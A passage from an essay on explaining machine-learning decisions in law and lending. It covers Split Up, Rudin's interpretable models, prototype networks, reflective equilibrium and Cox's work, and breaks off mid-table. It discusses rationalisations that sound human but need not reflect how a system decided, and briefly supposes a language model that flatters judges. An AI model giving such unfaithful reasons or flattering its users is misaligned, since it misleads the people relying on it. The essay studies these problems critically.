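Split Up, which was still under development when Aikenhead wrote about it, put this view into practice. In *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, Zeleznikow and Stranieri explain that a judge of the Family Court of Australia asked them in 1991 to model how the court divides property after a divorce. They based their research on legal realism and think that judges decide first and then write a "rationalisation". They use the same word for the reasons Split Up gives.

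A judge first works out which property the court can divide. Zeleznikow and Stranieri wrote rules for this, with help from a legal aid lawyer who had more than twenty years' experience. The judge then decides what percentage each spouse receives. The Family Law Act lists the relevant factors but doesn't specify how much each one counts, so the designers used neural networks for this step.

Experts arranged 99 factors into a hierarchy, which broke the problem into 35 smaller tasks. Each task combines a few factors into a conclusion that later tasks can use. Networks handle 21 tasks and rules handle the other 14. The networks learned from 103 past judgments, from which two people had extracted the facts by hand. In the last task, a network takes the husband's past contributions relative to the wife's, his future needs relative to hers, and the couple's wealth, and outputs a percentage.

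To explain that percentage, Split Up uses a scheme from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided every argument into four parts.

| Part | Role | Example from Split Up |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The husband is likely to receive 65% of the property |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | He has contributed much more than the wife, their future needs are similar, and the marriage is of average wealth |
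| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | Courts reward past contributions, and consider future needs if these are significant |
| Backing | The authority for the warrant | Section 79(4) of the Family Law Act and the case of *Noel v Noel* |

When a user questions the 65%, Split Up first shows the data. If the user doubts that the husband contributed much more, it shows the argument for that claim, which has its own data about direct contributions, indirect contributions and homemaking. If the user accepts the data but not the conclusion, it shows the warrant and then the backing.

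These reasons are partly faithful. The factors on the screen are the ones the network received, and the conclusions of earlier tasks do feed into later ones. But Zeleznikow and Stranieri point out that the explanation is independent of the method that produced the claim. The warrants therefore may not show how the network reached its conclusion. One warrant treats direct, indirect and homemaking contributions as equally important, while the network that compared the spouses' contributions learned its own weights from the cases. Nothing in the design makes the warrant and the weights agree. Another warrant, that courts reward past contributions, would support 60% or 70% as well as 65%.

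The predictions were fairly good. The designers tested the final network, which chose among 13 possible outputs, on cases they had left out of its training. Its answer was one or more places away from the judge's in 16% of cases, and three or more places away in 3%. The designers later compared Split Up's predictions with those of a group of lawyers and reported favourable results, but this comparison is not evidence that the reasons were good. Most of the training cases came from one registry, and the designers thought that Split Up modelled the thinking of judges in Melbourne rather than in more conservative parts of Australia. A judge elsewhere could cite the same section of the Act to support a different percentage.

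*Split up* (Stranieri and Zeleznikow, 1998) lists judges, registrars, mediators and lawyers as the system's users, and reports that all of them relied on effective explanations. Spouses could also use a prediction in negotiations to judge whether an offer was better than what a court would probably award. A list of the relevant factors and the law behind them helps them do this, even if it does not describe the network's weights.

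### A program that talks like a human player

Split Up at least showed its users which factors the networks had received. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to produce explanations that need not reflect the decision process at all. They trained a network to describe a program's moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, the way a human player would.

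They recorded 12 people from three continents thinking aloud as they played. The players then matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable remark for any combination of starting position, move and resulting position. They then trained a translation network on the generated remarks, treating positions and moves as one language and English as the other.

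The researchers tested the network on combinations they had held back, and counted a remark as correct if it matched the grammar rule for the situation. The network was correct 77.7% of the time when obstacles filled a quarter of the map, 68.7% when they filled half and 80% when they filled three quarters. Always using the most common rule would have scored between 16.8% and 20.4%. The remarks therefore usually suited the situation, but the researchers did not measure whether they matched whatever had led to the move.

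In a second study, 53 adults imagined living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave human-sounding reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. The participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were. The one that gave reasons received the most first places, a statistically significant lead over both the robot that announced its moves (p = 0.0059) and the one that displayed numbers (p < 0.001). One participant said that the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

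People evidently like such reasons, which is somewhat concerning. Participants praised the robot for letting them into its mind, although they had only heard how a human might have described the same move. Ehsan and colleagues accept that users who want a more accurate account may need other methods. Their system also had no equivalent of Brożek and colleagues' veto, because the robot's remarks never changed its moves.

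### The advocate's objection

A skilled advocate can defend either outcome, so a good defence may prove very little. Lee's imagined program, which could argue for conviction or acquittal on the same file, is an extreme case. Hutcheson gives a real example. In a patent dispute, he had a hunch that the device was a true invention, and he wrote an opinion to support it. One of the lawyers believed in hunches and the other did not, but both accepted the result. Hutcheson says he won over the sceptic by "the spell of my logomancy", or word magic, and he could presumably have argued just as persuasively for the other side.

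Hutcheson distinguished judges, who can go wherever a hunch leads, from advocates, who have to win for the client and follow only the hunches that help. The rational module that Brożek and colleagues propose is in the advocate's position, because the network tells it which conclusion to defend. The module's veto protects people only if the module sometimes fails to find a justification. Engineers could check this by giving it the opposite of each decision the network makes and asking it to justify that instead. If it justified those as well, its approval would be worth very little.

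Defenders of the view can reply that anyone may check public reasons against the law and the facts, wherever the reasons came from. Suppose the clerk wrote "refused for excessive debt" without knowing whether debt had affected the network's output. An applicant with no debts can prove it, which leaves the refusal without support. The law also limits which reasons people can give. Hutcheson thought that a judge could almost, but never quite, invent a new legal category, because it would have to fit among the existing ones. He also knew of judges who reached sound results but whose decisions higher courts hardly ever affirmed for the reasons the judges had given. Those courts were evidently examining the reasons as well as the results.

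How far such checks protect people depends on how much the law and the facts leave open. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light. The driver could not reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket, because the film and the rule settle the matter. But if a husband receives 60% when the same reasons would have supported 65%, something other than those reasons must have fixed the figure. Split Up's designers used networks mainly where the Act gave judges wide discretion. The networks therefore had most influence where reasons found afterwards limit the result least.

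Somebody also has to check the reasons, and Medvedeva notes that review by legal experts is costly, subjective and impractical on a large scale. A system that writes reasons for thousands of decisions a day could easily produce more than anyone has time to read.

Checking each case separately can miss a problem that runs through all of them. Suppose a lender's network marks down older applicants, and a clerk justifies each refusal by citing real debts in the applicant's file. Those debts are a proper ground for refusing credit, but younger applicants with the same debts get loans. An older applicant could confirm everything in the refusal letter and still not learn that age had decided the matter. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, makes a similar point about public benefits, where telling someone why they were refused may not reveal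 systemic bias in the data.

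## The view that only the reasons actually at work count

People who hold that only the reasons actually at work count would say the lender gave the older applicant no reason at all, because the refusal letter left out the applicant's age. They think the lender should not use the network if nobody can find out what decides such cases.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends a strict version of this view. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. People often explain such a model by building a second, simpler one to imitate it. Bueno and Peng had noticed that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. Rudin adds that an imperfect imitation can't be trusted, because if it agrees with the original only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong,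 and readers cannot tell whether theirs is.

Even close agreement would not show that the two models use the same reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS did not use it.

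The dilemma is less convincing when the explanation covers a single case. A statement that one applicant's debts made the difference can be exactly right, though nobody could use it to decide other applications. But someone still has to show that it is right, and if they use a method such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, the worry about approximation applies again.

Rudin proposes using interpretable models, whose stated reasons are the steps of their computation. One such model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and if the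 people entering them make mistakes 1% of the time, over half of all forms will contain an error.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

The first rule has little effect unless equally good interpretable models exist. Rudin thinks they often do, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as ages and debts. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many different models may fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and that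 if enough do, at least one is probably simple.

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) support Rudin. They find no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call this strong evidence but note that it mostly concerns models that add up a separate effect for each feature. They compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a lender might have to try several methods. Methods that aim for very compact models also took much longer to train.

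Newer black boxes have made the comparison harder for Rudin. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested TabICLv2, a large pretrained network that can make predictions about a new dataset from labelled examples without further training. These are some of their average accuracies on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each:

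| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues' method | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine, which adds up a visible contribution from each feature, nearly matches CatBoost on most of the collections but trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. Logistic regression, which Rudin lists among the simple methods that often do as well as complex ones, is 6 to 11 points behind. Eisenberg and colleagues get closer by fitting a weighted sum of the features to the whole dataset, then correcting it with past cases that TabICLv2 represents as similar to the new one. The user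 can read the final sum, but it doesn't show why TabICLv2 treated those cases as similar.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reply to Rudin directly. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across 13 datasets, black boxes averaged 0.917 and an interpretable additive model 0.900. When they rebuilt predictions using only explanations of the black boxes, the best explanation method reached 0.895. They conclude that someone who uses a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They accept that this does not settle the debate, which is partly about whether people can audit and contest decisions.

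Rudin's rule would still count against COMPAS if the Florida result holds elsewhere. In many other cases the black box is a point or two better, so the rule as written would not apply. Someone would then have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order to get the real reasons. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be larger where the data have very many dimensions or the patterns are subtle.

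### A network that classifies by prototypes

Images are data of that kind. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, whose team included Rudin, designed an image classifier that makes its comparisons visible. In their first test, it identified handwritten digits as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the image from 784 pixel values to 40 numbers, which place it at a point in a 40-dimensional space.
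2. The network computes the squared distance from that point to each of 15 prototypes, which are points in the same space that it learned during training.
3. It multiplies the distances by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each digit.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable digit.

This resembles the similarity formula for kernel machines, with 15 prototypes in place of all the past cases. A decoder, which reverses the encoder, turns each prototype into a picture people can look at.

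The vote works largely by elimination. The prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for the digit 8, so the farther an image is from it, the more the image's score for 8 falls. For one image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all looked like 6s, and the network gave 6 a probability of 99.99%.

A network trained only for accuracy might learn prototypes that look like nothing at all. Li and colleagues therefore used a loss function with four terms:

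L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises wrong answers, and R penalises differences between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, so lowering it keeps every prototype close to a real case. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, so lowering it spreads the prototypes across the data. The λs weight the last three terms. When the researchers removed R₁ in a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. When they removed R₂, some prototypes were near duplicates and others were missing.

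These additions reduced accuracy very little. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% and 99.24% for two similar networks without prototypes. In identifying the angle of view in pictures of cars, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one picture out of 154. On pictures of clothing it scored 89.95%, while standard networks of similar complexity scored between 87.6% and 92.5%.

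### Whether a precedent is a reason

The prototypes and distances are a faithful account of the last part of the computation, because they produced the output. Whether they amount to a reason depends on what the network is deciding. Resembling other 6s is most of what makes a mark a 6, so for digits the comparison comes close to a justification. A loan applicant whom the network placed near three people who defaulted would want to know what they had in common with those people and whether it was relevant to repaying a loan. Lawyers ask the same about precedents, and they distinguish one case from another by pointing to a relevant difference. The network's distances don't allow this, because a distance is a single number and does not identify the differences behind it.

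Rudin describes a later network that gives more detail by comparing parts of images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those typical of the species. This narrows down how the bird resembles others of its species, although a viewer still has to guess whether the colour or the shape of the head mattered.

A network may also judge similarity differently from a person. One of Li and colleagues' prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are stronger than its weight for 2 (−2.69). They suggest that the shape would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if its ends met. That is plausible, but they came up with this interpretation after training, and the network was supposed to make such interpretations unnecessary.

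The same difficulty arises with data in tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) alters a pretrained network so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The altered network performed about as well as black-box models on 55 datasets, and a user can see exactly how much each past case counted. But the weights depend on distances in a space that the network learned, so the user cannot see why one case counted more than another.

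### Similar cases found afterwards

Engineers can also show past cases alongside the output of an ordinary network. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, reviewed systems that pair a network with a separate program that retrieves similar cases. They screened 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that fitted their definition.

In their main example, a network predicts the price of a house. Engineers estimate how much each feature matters to the network, for instance by setting the feature to zero and measuring how much the predictions change on average. The second program uses these estimates to weight the features when it searches the same data for similar houses. It then shows the user those houses and their prices.

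The houses on the screen did not produce the prediction. If the engineers deleted the second program, the network would still predict the same price. By contrast, moving a prototype in Li and colleagues' network would change that network's scores. Keane and Kenny therefore classify the method as post hoc. It may still justify a prediction well, since the prices of similar houses are evidence that the prediction is sensible.

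An explanation based on retrieved cases is only as faithful as the estimates of what matters to the network. Those estimates often apply one set of weights to every house, although the number of rooms may matter more in some places than others. Keane and Kenny add that users need enough expertise to relate the retrieved cases to the new one, and that researchers have rarely tested these explanations on users.

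### Neurons as reasons for and against

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb try to describe what happens inside a network in terms of propositions. They treat each neuron, a unit that produces a number called its activation, as a reason for or against propositions such as "this image shows a 3".

They run the network on a sample of inputs and record the neuron's activation on each. They begin by treating every input as equally likely, then multiply the probability of each by eᵃ, where a is the neuron's activation on that input. This makes inputs with high activations more likely and changes the odds that the proposition is true. The neuron's strength as a reason is:

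strength = ½ ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

Suppose two of the four images in the sample show a 3, so the old odds are 1. If the neuron's activation is 1 on both 3s and −1 on the other two images, the new odds are e ÷ e⁻¹ = e², or about 7.4, and the strength is 1. If the activation were the same on all four images, the strength would be 0. A negative strength would make the neuron a reason against the proposition that the image shows a 3. The real experiment used 1,024 images, and one neuron had a strength of 2.36 for that proposition.

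A strength only shows that the neuron's activation correlates with the proposition, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened on the network. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Forcing the network to output a particular digit was harder and worked roughly 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten activations reversed about 98% of the correct answers.

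This is good evidence that the method finds neurons that can affect the output. However, the researchers often pushed activations to several times their original size in the opposite direction, so the tests are weaker evidence about what determines the output in an ordinary case. The propositions were also about the answer itself, and someone who wants to know why an image counts as a 3 learns little from hearing that certain neurons favour "this is a 3". A loan applicant would need propositions about the facts in their file, such as "the applicant is over 50", and evidence that the neurons favouring them contributed to the refusal.

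### Language models and bad reasons

Large language models have no full equivalent of a prototype network. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested only a small one, and they quote the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for finding propositions inside AI systems. Miftachov and colleagues cite research that reconstructed language models' answers as similarity-weighted averages of the examples in their prompts. But nobody designed the models to work this way, and the method does not trace an answer back to the training texts.

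Someone who accepts only the reasons actually at work therefore could not let language models make high-stakes decisions, at least for now. They might still let one extract facts from an applicant's documents and leave the decision to an interpretable model. The applicant would then know which facts counted, but if the language model had misread a document, nobody could explain why.

The reason actually at work can also be a bad one. The CORELS rules predict arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences. A 19-year-old with a clean record could learn that the model predicted his arrest because of his age and sex. If a judge denied him bail because of that prediction, he would have strong grounds for complaint even though the explanation was perfectly faithful.

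Rudin could reply that the man can complain only because the rules are visible. She mentions a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She argues that an interpretable model would have made the problem obvious. Visibility is an advantage, but people need some standard for judging reasons before they can recognise a bad one. Everyone can see that the word "portable" is irrelevant to a diagnosis, but whether a court may hold a man's age against him is a matter of principle, which the rules that CORELS found in the Florida data cannot settle.

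## The view that principles should be drawn from past decisions and fed back

People usually approach a question of this kind by comparing cases. Courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so someone might ask what principle could support both that practice and refusing bail to a 19-year-old because he is young. If no principle can support both, at least one of the practices should change.

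Some people want to treat a neural network's decisions in the same way, by inferring general rules, or induced principles, from the decisions and retraining the network on them. The argument for this comes from three philosophers who were writing about logic, ethics and law rather than computers.

### Goodman on rules and inferences

Nelson Goodman (1954), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, asked what justifies a prediction about unseen cases. He started with deduction, where the answer seems easier. People defend a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, without having to check its conclusion against the facts. But the rules need a justification too. Some philosophers had traced them to self-evident axioms and others to the nature of the human mind. Goodman thought that a rule of logic is valid if it agrees with the particular inferences people make and accept. People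 drop a rule if it leads to an inference that nobody will accept.

This looks circular, because the rules justify the inferences and the inferences justify the rules. Goodman replied that "this circle is a virtuous one". When a rule and an inference conflict, people change whichever they are more willing to give up, and continue until the rules and inferences agree. He thought neither needs further justification.

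Goodman said the same about predictions. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that people predict from habit, after seeing one kind of event repeatedly follow another. Critics objected that Hume had explained where predictions come from without showing that anyone is entitled to make them. Goodman defended Hume, arguing that once someone has accurately described which predictions count as valid, they don't also have to justify them. A network trained on past cases predicts much as Hume described, and Aikenhead worried that a rule drawn from one would only summarise how earlier cases came out. If Goodman is right, a summary of past practice can justify a decision, as long as people are also prepared to use it to correct the practice.

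Goodman compared the process to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to cover what people already call trees and exclude what they refuse to call trees. People can then use it to settle doubtful cases. They sometimes let a definition overrule ordinary usage, as when they accepted a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. Goodman also showed that many conflicting rules fit the same past cases, so fitting those cases cannot be the only test of a rule.

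### Rawls on considered judgments

John Rawls made this a method for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until the two agree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls started only from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. His examples included the convictions that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. Even these were "provisional fixed points", which someone could give up for a good enough reason.

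The next task is to find principles that account for the judgments. Someone who only makes their initial opinions consistent reaches what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium. Rawls preferred a wide one, for which people also examine rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and findings from subjects such as psychology and economics. They may change their minds completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people can only get closer to a wide equilibrium.

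### Dworkin's ideal judge

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to reason in a similar way. In "Hard Cases" (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill and patience. In a hard case, Hercules looks for the principles that best fit and justify past statutes and decisions, then decides the new case by those principles.

Dworkin illustrated this with *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a woman whose husband and children were in a car accident. She heard about it about two hours later and suffered nervous shock after seeing them in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene. Hercules can reject the principle that nobody may recover damages for emotional injury, because it does not fit those decisions. A rule that only people at the scene may recover damages would fit, but Dworkin thought it drew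 an arbitrary line. A more promising principle is that careless people must compensate others for any emotional injury they could reasonably have foreseen. It accounts for the earlier decisions and supports the woman's claim.

Hercules may treat some past decisions as mistakes, but he cannot discard a decision just because it is inconvenient. He has to show that his account of the law justifies the record better than an account that treats fewer or different decisions as mistakes.

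### The procedure in outline

Despite their different subjects, Goodman, Rawls and Dworkin describe much the same procedure:

1. Collect past decisions, leaving out those that people had reason to think unreliable from the start.
2. Propose principles that would account for the decisions.
3. Find the misfits, where a principle and a decision disagree.
4. For each misfit, revise either the principle or the decision.
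5. Apply the revised principles to new cases, and go back if they give results that nobody can accept.

Suppose a lender draws principles from 10,000 of its network's decisions. An analyst proposes a rule of refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income, and the rule matches 9,600 of the decisions. In 150 of the others, the network accepted people who had large debts but also large savings. The lender agrees that savings matter and adds an exception to the rule. In the remaining 250, the network refused people over 55 whose debts were small. Nobody at the lender can defend those refusals, so the lender reverses them and retrains the network on the corrected decisions. A month later, someone applies who has no debts and no income. The rule would accept them, so it needs another revision.

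Even collecting the decisions takes some care. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, describes a finding by Balagopalan and colleagues that people are less likely to say a social media post breaks a rule against hate speech than to say it contains hate speech. A principle drawn only from judgments about what posts contain would therefore be stricter than the one people use when they enforce the rule.

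The last two steps matter most. If the lender had stopped after finding the misfits, it would have had a good description of its network but no grounds for preferring the rule to the exceptions. "Refuse older people with small debts" would have been as accurate a summary of those 250 cases as any other. When the lender decides what to revise, it takes a position on which refusals were wrong, and an applicant can dispute that position. Applying the principle to new cases then reveals its weaknesses and commits the lender to it, which merely announcing it would not do.

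### What a learned system would gain

On Goodman's account, people argued validly long before anyone wrote down a rule of logic, and they found the rules by examining how they already argued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a comparison with Socrates, who helped his pupils turn "inarticulate hunches" into explicit beliefs. A network also starts without principles, and the fact that they come later is therefore no objection to them.

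Supporters of this view think a principle drawn from past decisions counts as a reason if it has held up against other cases and the network's outputs now depend on it. Split Up's warrants had legal support, but its percentages did not depend on them. The CORELS rules controlled every prediction, but nobody had tested them against other beliefs about age. If engineers successfully fed such a principle back into the network, it could explain an output and help justify it.

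This approach works only if the network's decisions are regular enough for a manageable set of principles to cover most of them, and if the retrained network follows those principles in cases unlike the corrected examples. People also have to judge the decisions that don't fit the principles. In Rawls's method, people reconsider their own judgments. A loan-scoring network has no convictions to reconsider, so its owners have to do the reconsidering. They reach an equilibrium among their own judgments, using the network's decisions only as material.

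There is also no established procedure for reflective equilibrium that could be programmed. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) noted in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers had discussed the method widely but had almost never tried to state it formally, and proposed their own model.

### Old faults in new principles

If a lender's staff discriminated against older applicants for years, a principle that fits their decisions may preserve the discrimination and make it look respectable. Rawls's restriction to considered judgments offers some protection, because the lender could leave out decisions by staff who were rushed or earned a commission on each loan. But the restriction concerns the circumstances of a judgment rather than its content, and a calm, well-informed person with nothing to gain can still be confidently wrong.

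Leaving out hesitant judgments may even make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality. If they discard their uncertain judgments, they lose the ones that might have corrected the rest. Engineers could make the same mistake if they ignored a network's less confident outputs when looking for principles.

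Other critics doubt considered judgments altogether. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and that expertise did not reduce the effect. Peter Singer argues that people object to pushing someone off a bridge to save others, but not to diverting a trolley for the same purpose, because of emotional reactions that evolved before trolleys existed. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium can use such findings to discount the judgments they undermine. Singer objects that a method that absorbs every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that the method still forbids exempting a favoured class of judgments from revision.

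Scanlon's reply works for a lender only if arguments from outside its own records can change the result. A lender that retrained its network on the neatest summary of the network's past decisions would remove the inconsistencies, and some of those might have been the cases in which older applicants were treated fairly.

### Judging without principles

Jonathan Dancy and other particularists deny that good moral judgment needs principles. Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but if you discover that the friend stole it from a library, you may have no reason to give it back to the friend. On this view, a principle fed back into a network could make its decisions worse, because networks are good at letting the importance of one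 feature depend on the others.

One reply is to improve the principle, for example by saying that people should return borrowed things to their rightful owners. A particularist will expect another exception. A reply that concedes more to the particularist is that people can seek equilibrium without principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index of a later book by Rawls defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgments "at all levels of generality", and this might allow an equilibrium made up only of judgments about particular cases. A lender could then compare applicants directly and ask why one received a loan when another did not.

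This would still catch some bad refusals, but applicants would have no rule to plan around, and the lender would find it harder to tell sensitivity to context from inconsistency. A particularist judge can at least say which feature mattered in a case and why it mattered there. A network's flexibility is evidence of good judgment only if somebody can do the same for its outputs.

### Coherence and correctness

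A set of judgments can be consistent and still be wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that confidence in a moral belief is no evidence that the belief is credible, so making such beliefs coherent may only produce a consistent fiction. Someone who began with an unshakeable conviction that random killing is a duty might reach equilibrium and still believe it.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents the method as an account of justification rather than of truth. Scanlon adds that nobody has to accept another person's principles merely because that person followed the method carefully. If two people reach different results, they can find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. This is a reasonable reply to Brandt, but it implies that coherence alone does not settle who is right.

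Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a further safeguard: the background theories that support a principle should rest partly on grounds other than the judgments the principle was meant to explain. Otherwise they add nothing to its support. A lender's rule about debt, for example, needs support beyond its agreement with the network's past refusals. Repayment records would help, although the lender has none for the people it refused.

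### Whether correlations can answer a request for reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges would lack reasons however accurate they became. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict every judge's ruling, word for word, from patterns in earlier texts. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, its only truthful answer is that certain patterns of characters appeared in other documents. This answer does not offer a justification for the order, which is what Tom wanted. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks all data-driven AI systems are in the same position because they decide by correlation. On this view, better data would make them more accurate but would not change how they decide. Adding a persuasive opinion would not help either, since the opinion would not be the basis of the decision.

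Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that even a judge who mechanically applied a rule would meet the standard, because citing a rule is at least an attempt at justification. A defender of induced principles can reply that feeding them back into the network gives it such a rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that even a retrained network only predicts what people would regard as following the rule.

This answer has some force, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi also has no objection to traffic lights, because the law requires drivers to stop and the light is only part of that requirement. A lender could similarly adopt the principle, answer for it when applicants object, and use the network to apply it. The reasons would then be the lender's, but they would apply to a particular refusal only if the network had followed the principle in that case.

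### Cox on hardwiring Hercules

Even a network that followed its principles perfectly would be dangerous if people were unsure which principles it should have. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this uncertainty normative because it is about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. For example, the designers of a self-driving car might not know which way it should turn even if it could predict exactly who would be hurt in each possible collision.

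Cox first shows how this uncertainty affects human judges. An imaginary Judge Mann has to rule on a researcher who hacked a runaway car and steered it into a cyclist to save a crowd. One legal theory favours the cyclist and another favours the researcher. Mann finds them equally plausible, and a wrong ruling would be equally serious under either, so he can rationally flip a coin. But he cannot rationally say so in his opinion, because a coin flip is the wrong basis for a ruling under both theories. He gives the winning theory's reasons instead, which are not his operative reasons. Cox concludes that a demand for operative reasons does not favour human judges over machines. The example also shows a risk in drawing principles from published opinions, since the reasons in them may not have decided the cases.

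Designers who are unsure which theory of judging is right might build the one they find most plausible into the machine. In one of Cox's two examples of how this can go wrong, the favoured theory allows a ruling for either side, while its rival allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine that follows the favoured theory might rule for the defendant.

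The other example concerns the stakes. Suppose the designers are 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one costs 100, the expected costs are:

- ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

A machine with only the favoured theory would rule for the defendant anyway. The calculation assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale, and Cox warns that they may not. Nobody has a general solution to that problem.

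New cases can also cast doubt on a principle that seemed settled. Cox's driving instruction not to swerve for squirrels is sound, but it fails for kangaroos. An unfamiliar case may show that a machine has misapplied its principle, or that people were less sure of the principle than they thought.

Cox concludes that people should stop asking whether humans or machines make better decisions and ask how much to settle in advance. A broad rule suits driving, where there is no time to deliberate. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so it may be better for them to settle less at a time. Cox cites with interest recent work on machines that are uncertain about their objectives, act cautiously and ask people questions, and suggests that they might have a place even in court. Language models could also help judges notice where their principles conflict, though a model that flatters judges might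 make them overconfident. Cox offers no method for deciding how much to settle at once.

This is a strong objection to feeding a principle back once and never revising it. It is less of a problem for someone who treats principles as provisional, as Rawls treated convictions. A lender could have its system refer an application to a person whenever two plausible principles conflicted over it. But the system would refer only the conflicts that somebody had anticipated, and it would still decide automatically when an applicant's circumstances were new in some other way.

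## How a rationalisation differs from an induced principle

A clerk may write "refused for excessive debt" on one file, and an analyst may use the same words after finding that a network generally refuses people with excessive debts. The clerk's reason is a rationalisation, and the analyst's may be an induced principle. The difference is in how each of them treats the reason when other applicants come up.

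### Eight loan applications

Suppose a lender's network has decided eight applications, with incomes and debts in thousands:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Debt as a share of income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | Refused |
| 2 | 36 | 6 | 17% | Accepted |
| 3 | 60 | 21 | 35% | Refused |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 20% | Accepted |
| 5 | 30 | 9 | 30% | Refused |
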